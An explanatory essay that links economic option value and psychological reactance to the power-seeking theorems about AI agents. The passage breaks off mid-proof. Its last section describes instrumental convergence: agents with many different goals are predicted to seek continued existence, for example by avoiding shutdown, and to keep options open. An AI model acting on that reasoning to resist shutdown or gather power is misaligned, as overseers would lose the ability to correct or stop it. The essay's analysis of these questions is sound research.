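# Autonomy-seeking as the preservation of future options, and its parallel to power-seeking

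## What an option is worth to an agent that may need it later

Option preservation, or option-keeping, means acting so that options stay available, for whatever reason. An option is an outcome or course of action that an agent can still choose, now or later. People often preserve options, for example by keeping up a professional licence after leaving the profession or paying extra for a ticket they can exchange. They also object when someone else takes an option away, even one they had no use for. A tenant who has never gone up to the roof in her six years in a building might resent it when the landlord locks the roof door, even after admitting that she had no plans to go up there.

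Psychologists call the motivation to restore a lost or threatened freedom reactance. One possible explanation is that resisting confinement helped our ancestors often enough to become an inherited drive. That explanation doesn't apply to a machine, which has no ancestors. Suppose somebody is about to lock a door that a warehouse robot has never used. Would the robot still have a reason to give something up to keep the door open?

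*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute among AI researchers. Some expect highly intelligent agents to seek power in pursuit of their goals, while others suspect these colleagues of reading human instincts into software. Decades earlier, economists had worked out the narrower question of what it is worth to leave a choice open, mostly with wild land in mind. Their answer applies to an agent that is about to take an irreversible step before learning something it will later find out, whether or not the agent has human instincts.

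### An agent at a fork

The terms used here come from decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm or a program. A state is a situation the agent can be in ("in the flat, roof door unlocked"). An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it moves the agent to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by giving every state a score, which need not correspond to anything the agent feels. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher total score. States, actions and the rules for how actions change the state together make up a Markov decision process, which is the kind of model Turner and colleagues use.

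Something has final value for an agent that wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for an agent that wants it for what it leads to. The tenant might want access to the roof because one night in August her flat will be too hot to sleep in, or she might simply want to be someone who can go up there. Her letter to the landlord could be the same in either case.

An agent might face a fork. If it goes left, it reaches an end state, A, and cannot go back. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can go to any one of three end states, B, C or D, and stay there. Only the end states carry reward. Each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

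On the left the agent gets the value of A, which averages 1/2. On the right it gets the best of three draws. The chance that all three fall below some number x is x³, so the highest draw averages 3/4. In general the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so one end state is worth 1/2, two are worth 2/3, three 3/4 and four 4/5. The returns fall off quickly, with the second end state adding 1/6, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20.

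The figure of 3/4 assumes that the agent knows the rewards by the time it reaches the junction. If it had to choose its end state before learning them, B, C and D would each be worth 1/2 to it, and the right-hand path would be no better than the left. The right-hand path's advantage of 1/4 comes entirely from letting the agent choose after it learns the rewards.

The average could reflect the uncertainty of an agent that does not yet know what it will want, or of an observer who does not know what the agent wants even though the agent does. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but an agent that already knows A is worth 0.9 and the other three are worth less gives up nothing by turning left. The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly take the observer's position, averaging over many reward functions, while the economists assume that the agent itself does not yet know what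 it will want.

### Waiting for news

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) dealt with the destruction of natural environments. It began from a colleague's complaint that empirical studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probabilities as certain. The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarize this result in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, writing that a rational agent who expects more information before its later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

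Suppose a man owns a tract of wild land and is planning over two periods. Developing it now is worth 10 to him in total, and nobody can undo it. Developing it next period is worth 9, because he loses the first period's income. Left wild, the land will prove to be worth either 16 (if, say, a plant growing there yields a medicine) or 0, with equal chances. He will learn which at the start of the next period, whether or not he has developed the land.

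He does better on average by waiting than by developing now for 10. Half the time the news is good, and he keeps the land wild and has 16. The other half of the time the news is bad, and he develops late for 9, so waiting is worth 12.5 on average. He would miss this if he decided in the obvious way, by replacing the uncertain value of wild land with its average, because that average is only 8 and he would develop now.

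| What the owner does now | What he can do next period | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Develops | Nothing: the land stays developed | 10 |
| Keeps the land wild for good | Nothing | 8 |
| Waits, and no news comes | Develop or preserve, going by the average | 9 |
| Waits, and the news comes | Develop or preserve, knowing the answer | 12.5 |

Option value is the general term for what an agent gains by being able to choose later, when it will know more, instead of committing now. Quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term, is specifically the part of that gain that comes from the news. Here it is 3.5, the difference between 12.5 with the news and 9 without it.

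W. Michael Hanemann later gave the idea its standard definition. As Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, put it, option value is a conditional value of information. It is what the news is worth on condition that the owner has not yet developed. In symbols, with P for the later worth of preserving and D for the later worth of developing,

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

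where E means the expected value, or average. The formula sets the average of the best against the best of the averages. The fork has the same structure, with 3/4 for the average of the best and 1/2 for the best of the averages.

This quantity is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann derive that from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages. It also follows from the fact that an owner who hears the news can ignore it and do what he would have done anyway, so hearing it cannot leave him worse off on average. The result does not depend on risk aversion. The owner in the example is indifferent to risk, and he still waits because waiting has the highest average value. An older concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that he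 and Arrow added the "quasi" to distinguish the two.

Fisher and Hanemann also estimated the option value in a more realistic case, which they describe as partly hypothetical. Teosinte, the closest wild relative of corn, grows in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. One form of it is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, and breeders might use it to develop a perennial corn if nobody clears the habitat first. They assumed that preserving the land had only a one in four chance of paying anything, and that it would pay at most $6.82 billion. On those assumptions, the expected future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Yet the option value was still $0.328 billion, because in some possible futures the grass is worth more than whatever would have replaced it. They concluded that development should go ahead only if its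 immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that sum. These figures depend heavily on the assumed probabilities, so $0.328 billion shouldn't be taken as the actual value of the grass. But the case shows that an option can be worth something even when the agent will probably never use it, which is much the same position as the tenant with her roof.

Firms face the same problem when they build factories. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible, because the firm cannot recover its money, and that firms can usually delay it to wait for news about prices and costs. Irreversible investment is therefore especially sensitive to risk.

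People in laboratories also seem to follow this logic. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information their subjects could expect, framing present choices as portfolio decisions and later ones as investment decisions, and reported strong support for Henry's result. People therefore respond to the prospect of new information, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they calculate or follow a hunch that leads to the same choice.

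### How strong a reason to wait

The owner gains 2.5 by waiting, because waiting is worth 12.5 and developing at once is worth 10. This gain is different from the quasi-option value of 3.5, which is one reason to wait. Economists have confused the two in print more than once, and the confusion matters because the gain determines whether waiting is the better choice.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the decision into three values. The first is the net present value, which compares developing now with never developing, and is 10 − 8 = 2. The owner keeps the other two by waiting. The quasi-option value is 3.5. What Traeger calls the simple option value is 1, because even if no news ever came, the owner could still develop next period and get 9 instead of keeping wild land worth 8 on average. The owner should develop now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the other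 two. Here it is 2 against 4.5, so he waits and is 2.5 better off.

The 2.5 is the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investment. It is what an investor can get by choosing now or later, after learning the news, minus what the same investor can get by choosing now or never. Fisher argued in 1997 that this measure and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger's paper gives the general relation between them. In the land case, quasi-option value is 3.5, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 2.5.

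Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a kind of correction. An owner who forgets about the news compares 9 for waiting with 10 for developing, and wrongly develops. If he imagines a tax of 3.5 on development, he compares 9 with 6.5 and correctly prefers waiting, by the right margin. An owner who has already worked through the whole problem needs no tax, because his value of 12.5 for waiting already accounts for the news. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue in a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit of the land, and that anyone who does the analysis properly doesn't need to add it.

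They also insist that a positive quasi-option value can be outweighed. If developing now were worth 13 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the news would still be worth 3.5 to an owner who waits. But waiting would bring in only 12.5, so he should develop today, even though he would then learn about the plant too late to save it. Arrow and Fisher had already said in 1974 that irreversibility counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Quasi-option value therefore doesn't justify keeping every option open regardless of what the agent gives up, and a theory that recommended this would be a bad one.

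### Not knowing one's own future tastes

The landowner knows what he likes but not what the land is like. An agent can also be unsure what it will want later. The economist David Kreps studied this case by looking at how an agent chooses among menus when it will pick one item from the chosen menu later. Someone who knows her own tastes should value a menu only for its best item, so combining two menus gives her nothing beyond the better of the two. But people do value the extra items. A traveller packing for a train journey may prefer a bag with a novel and a history in it to a bag with either book alone, though she will have time for only one of them.

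Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked what such a chooser must be like. His conditions, for a finite stock of items, are these:

- She can rank all the menus, and her ranking is consistent: if she puts one menu at least level with a second, and the second at least level with a third, she puts the first at least level with the third.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it. This is preference for flexibility.
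- If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding the same items still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

The last condition follows from her ending up with only one item. If the novel suits her at least as well as the history book in every possible mood, adding a newspaper to the bag cannot make the history book worth packing.

Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is some list of possible future tastes, and a score for each item under each taste, such that she ranks every menu M by the total

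V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where s runs over the possible tastes and, for each s, the maximum picks out the item x in the menu that she would then like best. She chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

Suppose the traveller may be either tired or alert when she reads. The novel scores 5 if she is tired and 2 if she is alert, while the history scores 1 if she is tired and 6 if she is alert. If she packs only one book, the total across the two moods is 7 either way (5 + 2 or 1 + 6). If she packs both, she reads the novel when tired and the history when alert, and the total is 5 + 6 = 11. The extra 4 has the same source as the landowner's 3.5, except that what she later learns is about herself.

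The moods in this "as if" theorem are constructed from the traveller's choices, which do not determine everything about them. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models following Kreps cannot distinguish tastes from beliefs about which taste will turn up. If the traveller thought an alert mood half as likely as before, but the books mattered twice as much to her in that mood, every menu would have the same total as before. Sadowski addresses this by letting her choice of menu also depend on facts about the world.

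A harder problem is that two agents can make the same choices among menus for different reasons. Imagine a second traveller who has no intention of reading and simply likes to have more books in the bag. He ranks menus by counting the books. His ranking is consistent, he never prefers a smaller bag to a larger one that contains it, and he cannot violate the last condition because every added book makes the bag better. He therefore satisfies the conditions of Kreps's theorem, which represents his choices as if he were uncertain of his future tastes, with one possible mood for each book in which he wants only that book. He has no such moods. Having options has final value for him and instrumental value for the first traveller, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond their choices among menus. Likewise, a program that reliably picks the larger menu behaves as if it were unsure of its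 future tastes, whether or not anything in its code corresponds to a taste.

Preference for flexibility is also a substantive assumption, and many people violate it. Someone on a diet, for example, may prefer a kitchen with no cake in it. There are other good reasons to close options.

### Where the value disappears

Fisher (1997) argues that the chance to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker will learn something by waiting, and that this information has value only because the decision-maker can still act on it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more.

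If the owner learns nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth 9 and developing is worth 10, so waiting is a loss. Likewise, an agent at the fork that will never find out what B, C and D are worth may as well go left.

Information that cannot change the decision has no value. Suppose the wild land will turn out to be worth 8 or 0 instead of 16 or 0. Developing late brings in 9, which is more than either, so the owner will develop whatever he learns. The quasi-option value is zero, even though he starts out just as uncertain as before and learns the full truth.

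Suppose now that the wild land is again worth 16 if the news is good, but that the owner could clear the buildings next period at no cost and have the land back intact. The development's value of 10 is made up of 1 earned in the first period and 9 afterwards. He would develop at once, collect 1, hear the news, and then either keep the buildings for 9 or restore the land for 16. That comes to 1 + 12.5 = 13.5, which is more than the 12.5 from waiting. The news is still worth 3.5 to him, but he gets that value whether he develops now or waits, so it gives him no reason to wait. If restoring the land costs something, he pays only when the news is good, which is half the time, so developing now and waiting are equally good when the cost is 2. If it costs more than that, he should wait. A step that can be reversed may therefore still be worth avoiding, even if the cost of reversing it is only moderate.

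Everything so far assumes that information arrives on its own or through separate research, but sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 example is oil off the California coast, where only exploratory wells can establish what lies under the seabed. The prospect of information then strengthens the case for some development, as Freeman and others had argued. How much development it supports depends on how quickly the learning tails off. If the first well reveals most of what there is to know, one well may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases untypical of conservation, where the uncertainty is usually about the benefits of preserving, and biologists can study a plant without destroying its habitat. Such cases may be less rare for an agent exploring an unfamiliar world, because it will sometimes have to give up one option to find out what the others are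 worth.

The simple results also assume that the choice is all-or-nothing. Hanemann warns in his 1989 article, *Information and the concept of option value*, that some of its conclusions need modification when development can come in any amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for decision-makers with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning those very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

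None of these calculations depends on ancestors or feelings about locks. The robot has a reason to keep its door open if it may come to need the door, will know more later about whether it does, and would find the door hard to reopen. The landowner has a reason to wait under the same conditions. If the robot's task is fixed, fully known and never involves the door, it has no such reason. The same applies to the tenant. If the landlord would unlock the roof within the hour whenever she asked, the locked door would barely limit her, and any remaining resentment would need another explanation.

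An agent can have a reason to keep an option open and still not act on it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages and so ignored the value of waiting. If trained economists can overlook that value, a program can too, unless something in its design or training makes it take its own later choices into account.

People disagree about what makes an agent keep its options open. Evolution may have given people and other animals a drive to do so that works without any calculation of the benefit. Open options may also help with almost any goal, so that a capable agent would come to protect them whatever it was after. Designers may put the objective in themselves, by building an agent to seek out states from which it can do many things. Or capability alone may not lead an agent to keep options open, and only agents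 with particular goals and circumstances may find open options worth what they give up for them.

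## Reactance as an evolved drive to protect future freedoms

An inherited drive could explain why the tenant might keep resenting the locked roof door even if her landlord would unlock it within the hour. Other people would sometimes have tried to take away freedoms that her ancestors might have needed later. If the ancestors who resisted left more descendants, she could have inherited their resistance even though access to the roof hardly matters.

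The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966 to describe how people respond when they lose a freedom. The claim that this response evolved to preserve future options needs separate evidence.

### From losing a freedom to restoring it

*Don't Tread on Me*, a research review by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), describes the process in four steps. The first step is a freedom, which Brehm defines as an act or opinion that a person believes is open to her. She may have used it before, be able to use it now or expect to be able to use it in future. She has to know about it and feel capable of it, so a tenant who had never heard of the roof would have no freedom to lose. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* likewise includes acts that people believe they can perform "some time in the future", so the theory covers freedoms that people aren't currently using.

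Next, something threatens or eliminates the freedom. A ban that makes the act impossible eliminates the freedom, while a threat only makes the act harder or puts pressure on the person. Even a favour can be a threat if the person who receives it feels obliged to return it.

The person then becomes motivated to get the freedom back. Brehm thought nobody could measure this state, and early researchers inferred it from what people did afterwards. Over the last 20 years, psychologists have developed direct measures, usually questionnaires about anger and negative thoughts.

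Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing. When the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now under the legal age drank more. A student who couldn't get a drink might watch friends drink instead, or turn against whoever made the rule. People also tend to find the forbidden thing more attractive. If nothing they try works, they may give up and feel helpless.

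People don't always resist limits on their freedom. They often obey leaders and follow majorities, and sometimes they decide that what they can't have wasn't worth having. Brehm's theory is an attempt to identify when they resist instead.

Brehm also suggested that freedom of choice may have evolutionary roots. Rosenberg and colleagues reason that weighing one's options and picking a suitable action is probably adaptive. This explains why it helps to be able to choose among the options one has, but not why people would defend options they aren't using. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, reactance theory assumes an innate desire for autonomy.

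### Why evolution might install a drive

A forager might have a neighbour who wants to keep her away from a spring she never visits. She can't know whether a drought will dry up the springs she does use. If she lets the neighbour settle there, she may never get the spring back without a fight. To work out what the spring is worth to her, she would have to estimate the chance of a drought and the state of every other spring while the neighbour stands in front of her. Someone who just got angry would respond faster, and might do better on average.

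An invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose other people try to close off 100 options to her over her lifetime. Five would later have been worth 40 units each to her, and the rest nothing. She can save any option by protesting, which takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If she protests every time, she saves 200 units of value and uses 100 on protests, for a net gain of 100. If she instead thinks every case through, which takes 0.5 units each time, and correctly picks out three of the five valuable options, she saves 120 but uses 50 on thinking and 3 on protests, for a net gain of 67. She does better by protesting without thinking, even though 95 of her 100 protests save nothing of value.

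If each protest sets her back 3, however, protesting every time leaves her 100 worse off, while thinking every case through still leaves her 61 better off. She could do better than either by protesting only over the 20 options that look most important at a glance, provided that these include four of the five she will need. Those protests would set her back 60 and save 160, leaving her 100 better off. So where fights are damaging, evolution should favour a drive that responds to quick signs of how much a loss might matter later.

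In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue that natural selection gave us a need of this general kind. They call the need for control "a biological imperative for survival" and support the claim partly with research on animals. Given two options with the same expected reward, both animals and people prefer the one that leads to a further choice, even though making that choice takes extra effort. Rodents restrained painlessly have faster heart rates, release more stress hormones and develop gastric ulcers. In captivity, species with large natural home ranges pace more and lose more of their infants. Captive animals pace less and have less of the stress hormone cortisol when they are given access to another part of their habitat.

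Human infants also object to losing control. If four-month-olds learn that something they do brings a reward, and an experimenter then breaks the connection, they become upset even though the rewards keep coming. People may also bear a painful noise better if they believe they could stop it, even if they never do. This evidence is the closest to the tenant's position, because the benefit comes from an option that stays unused.

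The infant experiment is hard to explain without a need for control, because the infants lost no rewards. Still, four months is long enough to learn something about cause and effect. The captivity findings are easier to explain in other ways, since a small cage takes away exercise as well as choice.

Control is also different from having options. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, describe a game-show contestant who may open any one of three closed doors. She can choose freely but has little control over what she wins. Conversely, an animal with a single lever that reliably delivers food has control over its food but few options. A need for control could therefore have evolved because it helped animals get what they wanted at the time, even if keeping options for later brought no benefit. Leotti and colleagues also accept that experience can change how much people want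 control, and that learning what a society rewards may explain why cultures value choice differently.

### What makes reactance stronger

If reactance evolved to protect future options, it should be stronger when the threatened freedom is important, when nothing else could replace it, and when many freedoms are at risk together. Brehm's theory makes all three predictions. For example, taking away a food should arouse more reactance in a hungry person with nothing else to eat than in one with a full cupboard.

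The evidence for some of these predictions is thin. Rosenberg and colleagues report that few researchers have tested whether threats to irreplaceable freedoms arouse more reactance. A 1970 study supported the prediction about the share of freedoms at risk, but a 1975 study did not, and little research has followed.

An experiment on threats to later freedoms is more informative. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, recruited 99 women from introductory psychology classes at Duke University and ran them in pairs. Each woman rated her agreement with 15 statements on 31-point scales. She was then told that she would write short essays on five of the issues, and that she and her partner would have to argue the same side on some or all of them. Both women in each pair drew slips of paper that assigned the choice of side to the other. The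 experimenter added that the person choosing could ask for the other's preference first, so each woman had some reason to expect a say.

The first essay was about whether to discontinue federal aid to church-run schools. Each woman received a note, supposedly from her partner but prepared by the experimenter, naming the side she already favoured. In the control group, the note was worded as a preference for that side "if it's all right with you". In the other two groups, it was worded as a decision that both partners would take that side. One of these groups expected to choose their own sides on the remaining four essays, while the other expected a note before each one. Each woman then rated her opinion again before writing.

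| Group | First note | Remaining essays | Average change of opinion | Share moving away from their own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Asks for agreement | Partner chooses, with more notes to come | 1.37 points further towards own side | 30% |
| Low implied threat | Announces a decision | Each woman chooses for herself | 0.27 points away | 43% |
| High implied threat | Announces a decision | Partner chooses, with more notes to come | 4.17 points away | 63% |

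The low-threat and high-threat groups received the same note and differed only in what they expected afterwards. The high-threat group moved almost four points further away from their original opinions, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). The gap between the low-threat group and the control group was small enough to be chance. The order had a clear effect only when more orders were likely to follow, which fits a drive to protect later freedoms.

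Judging by the averages, most of the women didn't swap sides. In the high-threat group, those who had disagreed with the statement started at 8.44 on average and moved 5.38 points towards agreement, which left them short of the middle of the scale. Responses varied far more in this group than in the others, and over a third of its members did not move towards the other side at all.

Sensenig and Brehm checked several other explanations for the women's change of opinion. Dislike of a bossy partner probably wasn't the cause, because the three groups rated the partner about equally likeable and competent. The women also didn't seem to be venting anger on church schools by wanting to cut their funding, since those who had originally favored the cut moved away from that opinion and became kinder to the schools. Nor does receiving an order seem to have lowered the women's self-esteem and made their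 views more moderate, because those in the high-threat group became, if anything, more confident in their opinions.

These checks make reactance a more likely explanation, but they don't connect it with keeping options open for an unknown future. The later essays were minutes away and the women already had the list of topics, so they had little to learn about what they would need. Brehm and Sensenig had also tested implied threats in 1966, using choices between sets of pictures. People resisted a note that told them what to choose, but expecting more notes made no significant difference. Brehm and Sensenig thought they had made the threat of further notes too weak. They may be right, but the two studies still give one positive result and one null result.

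The women also gained nothing by changing their minds. They still had to write the essay, their partner couldn't know what they thought, and a weaker belief might have made the essay harder to write. An inherited drive could still produce this behaviour, because a drive can operate where it is useless, just as people can crave sugar when they have eaten enough. But this defence has to be used sparingly, because if the theory can explain both useful and useless resistance, no experiment could count against it.

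How strongly people resist also depends on whether resistance could still work. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites a 2012 study by Laurin and colleagues for the finding that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. Brehm's later work on effort offers a reason, since it holds that people stop trying when an act is beyond their capacities or isn't worth the effort (Brehm and Self, 1989). For example, a tenant is more likely to write an angry letter while her landlord is thinking about closing the roof than after he has bricked up the stairs to it.

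This fits a drive that evolved to keep options open, because protesting can't save an option that has gone for good, but it fits any other motive that avoids wasted effort equally well. Reactance also doesn't always fade once a rule takes effect. The students who drank more did so after the drinking age had risen, perhaps because they could still get alcohol.

### Where reactance departs from option value

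If there is no penalty for refusing, a parent has the same options whether an official advises her to vaccinate her child or tells her she must. Yet messages with words like "must" and "should" generally arouse more reactance than messages with "perhaps" and "maybe". People also resist more when they think someone is trying to persuade them. Conversely, reminding people that they are free to refuse a request can make them more likely to comply, though it gives them no new freedom.

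Someone who believes in the evolved drive could answer that a domineering tone is a sign of further threats to freedom. A person who says "must" today may use force tomorrow, whereas a landslide that blocks a path is no sign of future coercion. Perceived intent would then be another of the quick signs that prompt the forager to protest. This answer is plausible, but it implies that the drive responds to signs of danger to her options and not to the value of those options.

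Reactance can also make people choose worse. Botti and colleagues report research in which consumers turned down rewards or picked options they liked less, simply to assert their autonomy. An agent that cares about option value will also give up something now to keep a choice open, but only if it expects the choice to be worth more later. A shopper who picks the worse of two products because a salesman pushed the better one preserves no future options, unless her refusal discourages other salesmen from pressuring her.

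Reactance also differs from option value because it concerns only specific freedoms that people believe they already have. The value of an option does not depend on whether someone already has it. If two tenants were equally likely to need a key to the roof, it would be worth as much to one who had never had access as to one who was about to lose it. In Brehm's theory, only the tenant losing access would feel reactance.

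Psychologists have disagreed about whether people are protecting particular freedoms or their freedom to choose in general. Schumpe and Leander point out that Sharon and Jack Brehm, in their 1981 restatement of the theory, and other researchers since then took the second view. If that view is right, reactance should depend on how much autonomy a person needs overall, and an unrelated chance to exercise autonomy might reduce it.

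Uncertainty poses a more awkward problem for the evolutionary account. In a 2021 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it aroused no more reactance than a supportive message. Yet an agent that doesn't know what it will need has more reason to keep its options open, so a drive to do so should grow stronger under uncertainty, or at least not vanish. The result goes against that prediction, though the comparison is loose, because feeling unsure about one's life is different from not knowing whether one will need a particular freedom.

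### Other explanations of the same resistance

Schumpe and Leander use goal systems theory, a broader theory of motivation, to explain reactance by how people's goals connect to the means of achieving them. In their account, the total strength of the connections between a means and a person's goals is limited. If a means serves two goals, each connection is weaker and the means seems less effective for either. If it serves one goal and harms another, its connection to the goal it serves becomes stronger. A teenager at a party may therefore find a drug more tempting because her parents forbid it. Taking the drug conflicts with her goal of obeying them, so it seems a more effective way to enjoy herself.

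This account puts autonomy at the top of a hierarchy of goals, with defiance as one means of achieving it, and predicts that people will resist less when they have another. In experiments on advertising, Schumpe and her colleagues let some participants give their opinion of a decoy before they saw the advertisement being tested. These participants reported less reactance to the advertisement and liked the product more than people who hadn't been able to give an opinion.

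The decoy result counts against the idea that reactance tracks particular future options, because giving an opinion about one object reduced people's resistance even though it restored no freedom concerning another. The result fits a general need for autonomy that people can satisfy in more than one way, and such a need could still be inherited. Schumpe and Leander present their account as a complement to Brehm's theory. It mainly concerns how reactance works, so it leaves open whether evolution put autonomy at the top of the hierarchy and, if so, why.

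In self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, autonomy instead means acting willingly and feeling that one's actions come from oneself. Having many options is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A nurse who loves her work may feel autonomous even if the ward's rules leave her few decisions, while a shopper choosing among 30 brands of toothpaste may feel that she is only doing a chore. Botti and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more satisfied with an option they had chosen than with the same option imposed by someone else, but only when the choice was about pleasure rather than getting something practical done.

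The theory explains well why wording matters. "You must" makes a person feel that someone else is the source of her action, even if she would have done it anyway. It would also explain why the tenant might accept a locked door if she had agreed to it, but resent it if her landlord had locked it without asking. The theory is less good at explaining reactions to losses that involve no pressure. When a shop runs out of some products, customers become less satisfied and more likely to switch to another shop, even if they can still willingly buy their favourite. They therefore also seem to dislike losing the other options.

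Culture complicates both this theory and the idea of an inherited drive. Botti and colleagues cite research in which people in India were less likely than people in the United States to see the same behaviour as a choice. People who don't see something as a choice may not feel they have lost a freedom when someone takes it away. The drive could still be inherited if culture determines which acts people think of as freedoms, but then we couldn't predict from the drive alone what a given person will defend.

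Another evolutionary explanation is that reactance serves to deter people from dominating others, and keeping options is a side effect. Someone who gives way to small orders may invite larger ones. Resisting them gives other people a reason to leave her alone, even if it leaves her worse off at the time than obeying would. This would explain why intent matters so much and why people turn on whoever restricts them. It also fits the finding that people are more likely to see a message as a threat to their freedom when it comes from someone with power or authority over them, and less likely to resist one from a peer.

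Deterrence doesn't explain every case of reactance either. For example, people react when a shop runs out of stock, though nobody is trying to dominate them. Botti and colleagues also mention research in which limited-quantity promotions led people to behave aggressively towards vending machines, which can't be deterred. The women in the Duke experiment changed their opinions where their partners couldn't see, so the change couldn't have discouraged further orders. Supporters of the deterrence view would have to call these cases misfires, as supporters of the option-keeping view have to do with other cases.

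The Duke experiment can't be used to distinguish between the two evolutionary explanations, because a partner who is about to send four more orders is both a greater danger to later freedoms and a better target for deterrence. A clearer test would compare losses caused by people with equal losses caused by accident, and vary whether more losses were likely to follow. If people resisted an accidental loss more strongly when it threatened further losses, that would support a drive to keep options. If the prospect of further losses mattered only when a person caused the loss, deterrence would be the better explanation.

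## Option-keeping as a means to almost any goal: the power-seeking theorems

An agent might also protect its options without any inherited drive, because it has a goal and most goals are easier to reach with more options. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, a thesis called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists means that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed, including staying in existence, protecting one's final goals from change, acquiring resources and information, and keeping one's options open. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and the same applies to most other tasks.

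*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the usual way to derive a prediction about machines from this thesis. Continued existence is useful for many goals, so agents are likely to pursue it, for example by avoiding shutdown. To check whether "likely" is justified, we need ways to count both goals and options, which Turner and colleagues supplied.

### Counting options and measuring POWER

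An agent in a Markov decision process usually has far more policies than real alternatives, because policies that differ only in what the agent would do in states it never visits produce the same behavior. Turner and colleagues therefore count visit distributions. A visit distribution lists how much time the agent spends in each state if it follows a given policy, with later time discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

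In the earlier fork example, going left leads to the end state A, and going right leads to a junction with three end states, B, C and D. If γ is 0.9, an agent that goes left spends one step at the fork and the equivalent of nine steps at A (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). An agent that goes right to B spends one step at the fork, 0.9 at the junction and 8.1 at B. Four such distributions are available at the fork, one for each end state. Three are available at the junction, and one at A.

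Some options never give the agent an advantage. If it could move back and forth between B and C forever, it would have another visit distribution, but it could always do at least as well by staying in the better of the two. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can leave them out of their results.

They also define a measure called POWER, which is how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. In symbols,

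POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that reward. The fraction in front converts a total over all future time into an average per step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best end state beyond the junction gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The total discounted reward after the junction is 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8. The junction's POWER is therefore the average of the highest of three randomly drawn rewards, which is 3/4 if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A offers no further choice, so its POWER is the average of a single reward, 1/2. Neither figure depends on γ.

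POWER also changes very little when the agent takes a step it can immediately reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states with certainty in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The landowner who could clear his buildings at no cost was in a similar position, since building didn't commit him to anything.

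### What "most goals" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can count the ones for which it is best to go right. Turner and colleagues instead take one reward function and consider every way of assigning its rewards to the states. They call this collection of permutations the orbit of the reward function.

Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is at A in six of them and somewhere on the right in the other 18. Strictly, the theorems also permute the rewards of the fork and the junction, which gives 720 arrangements of six different rewards. But an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can ignore the rewards it collects on the way, so going right is still best in three quarters of the arrangements.

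The proof pairs goals. Suppose the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and start with a goal for which left is best.

| Goal | A | B | C | D | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| After swapping A and B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| After swapping A and C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Right |
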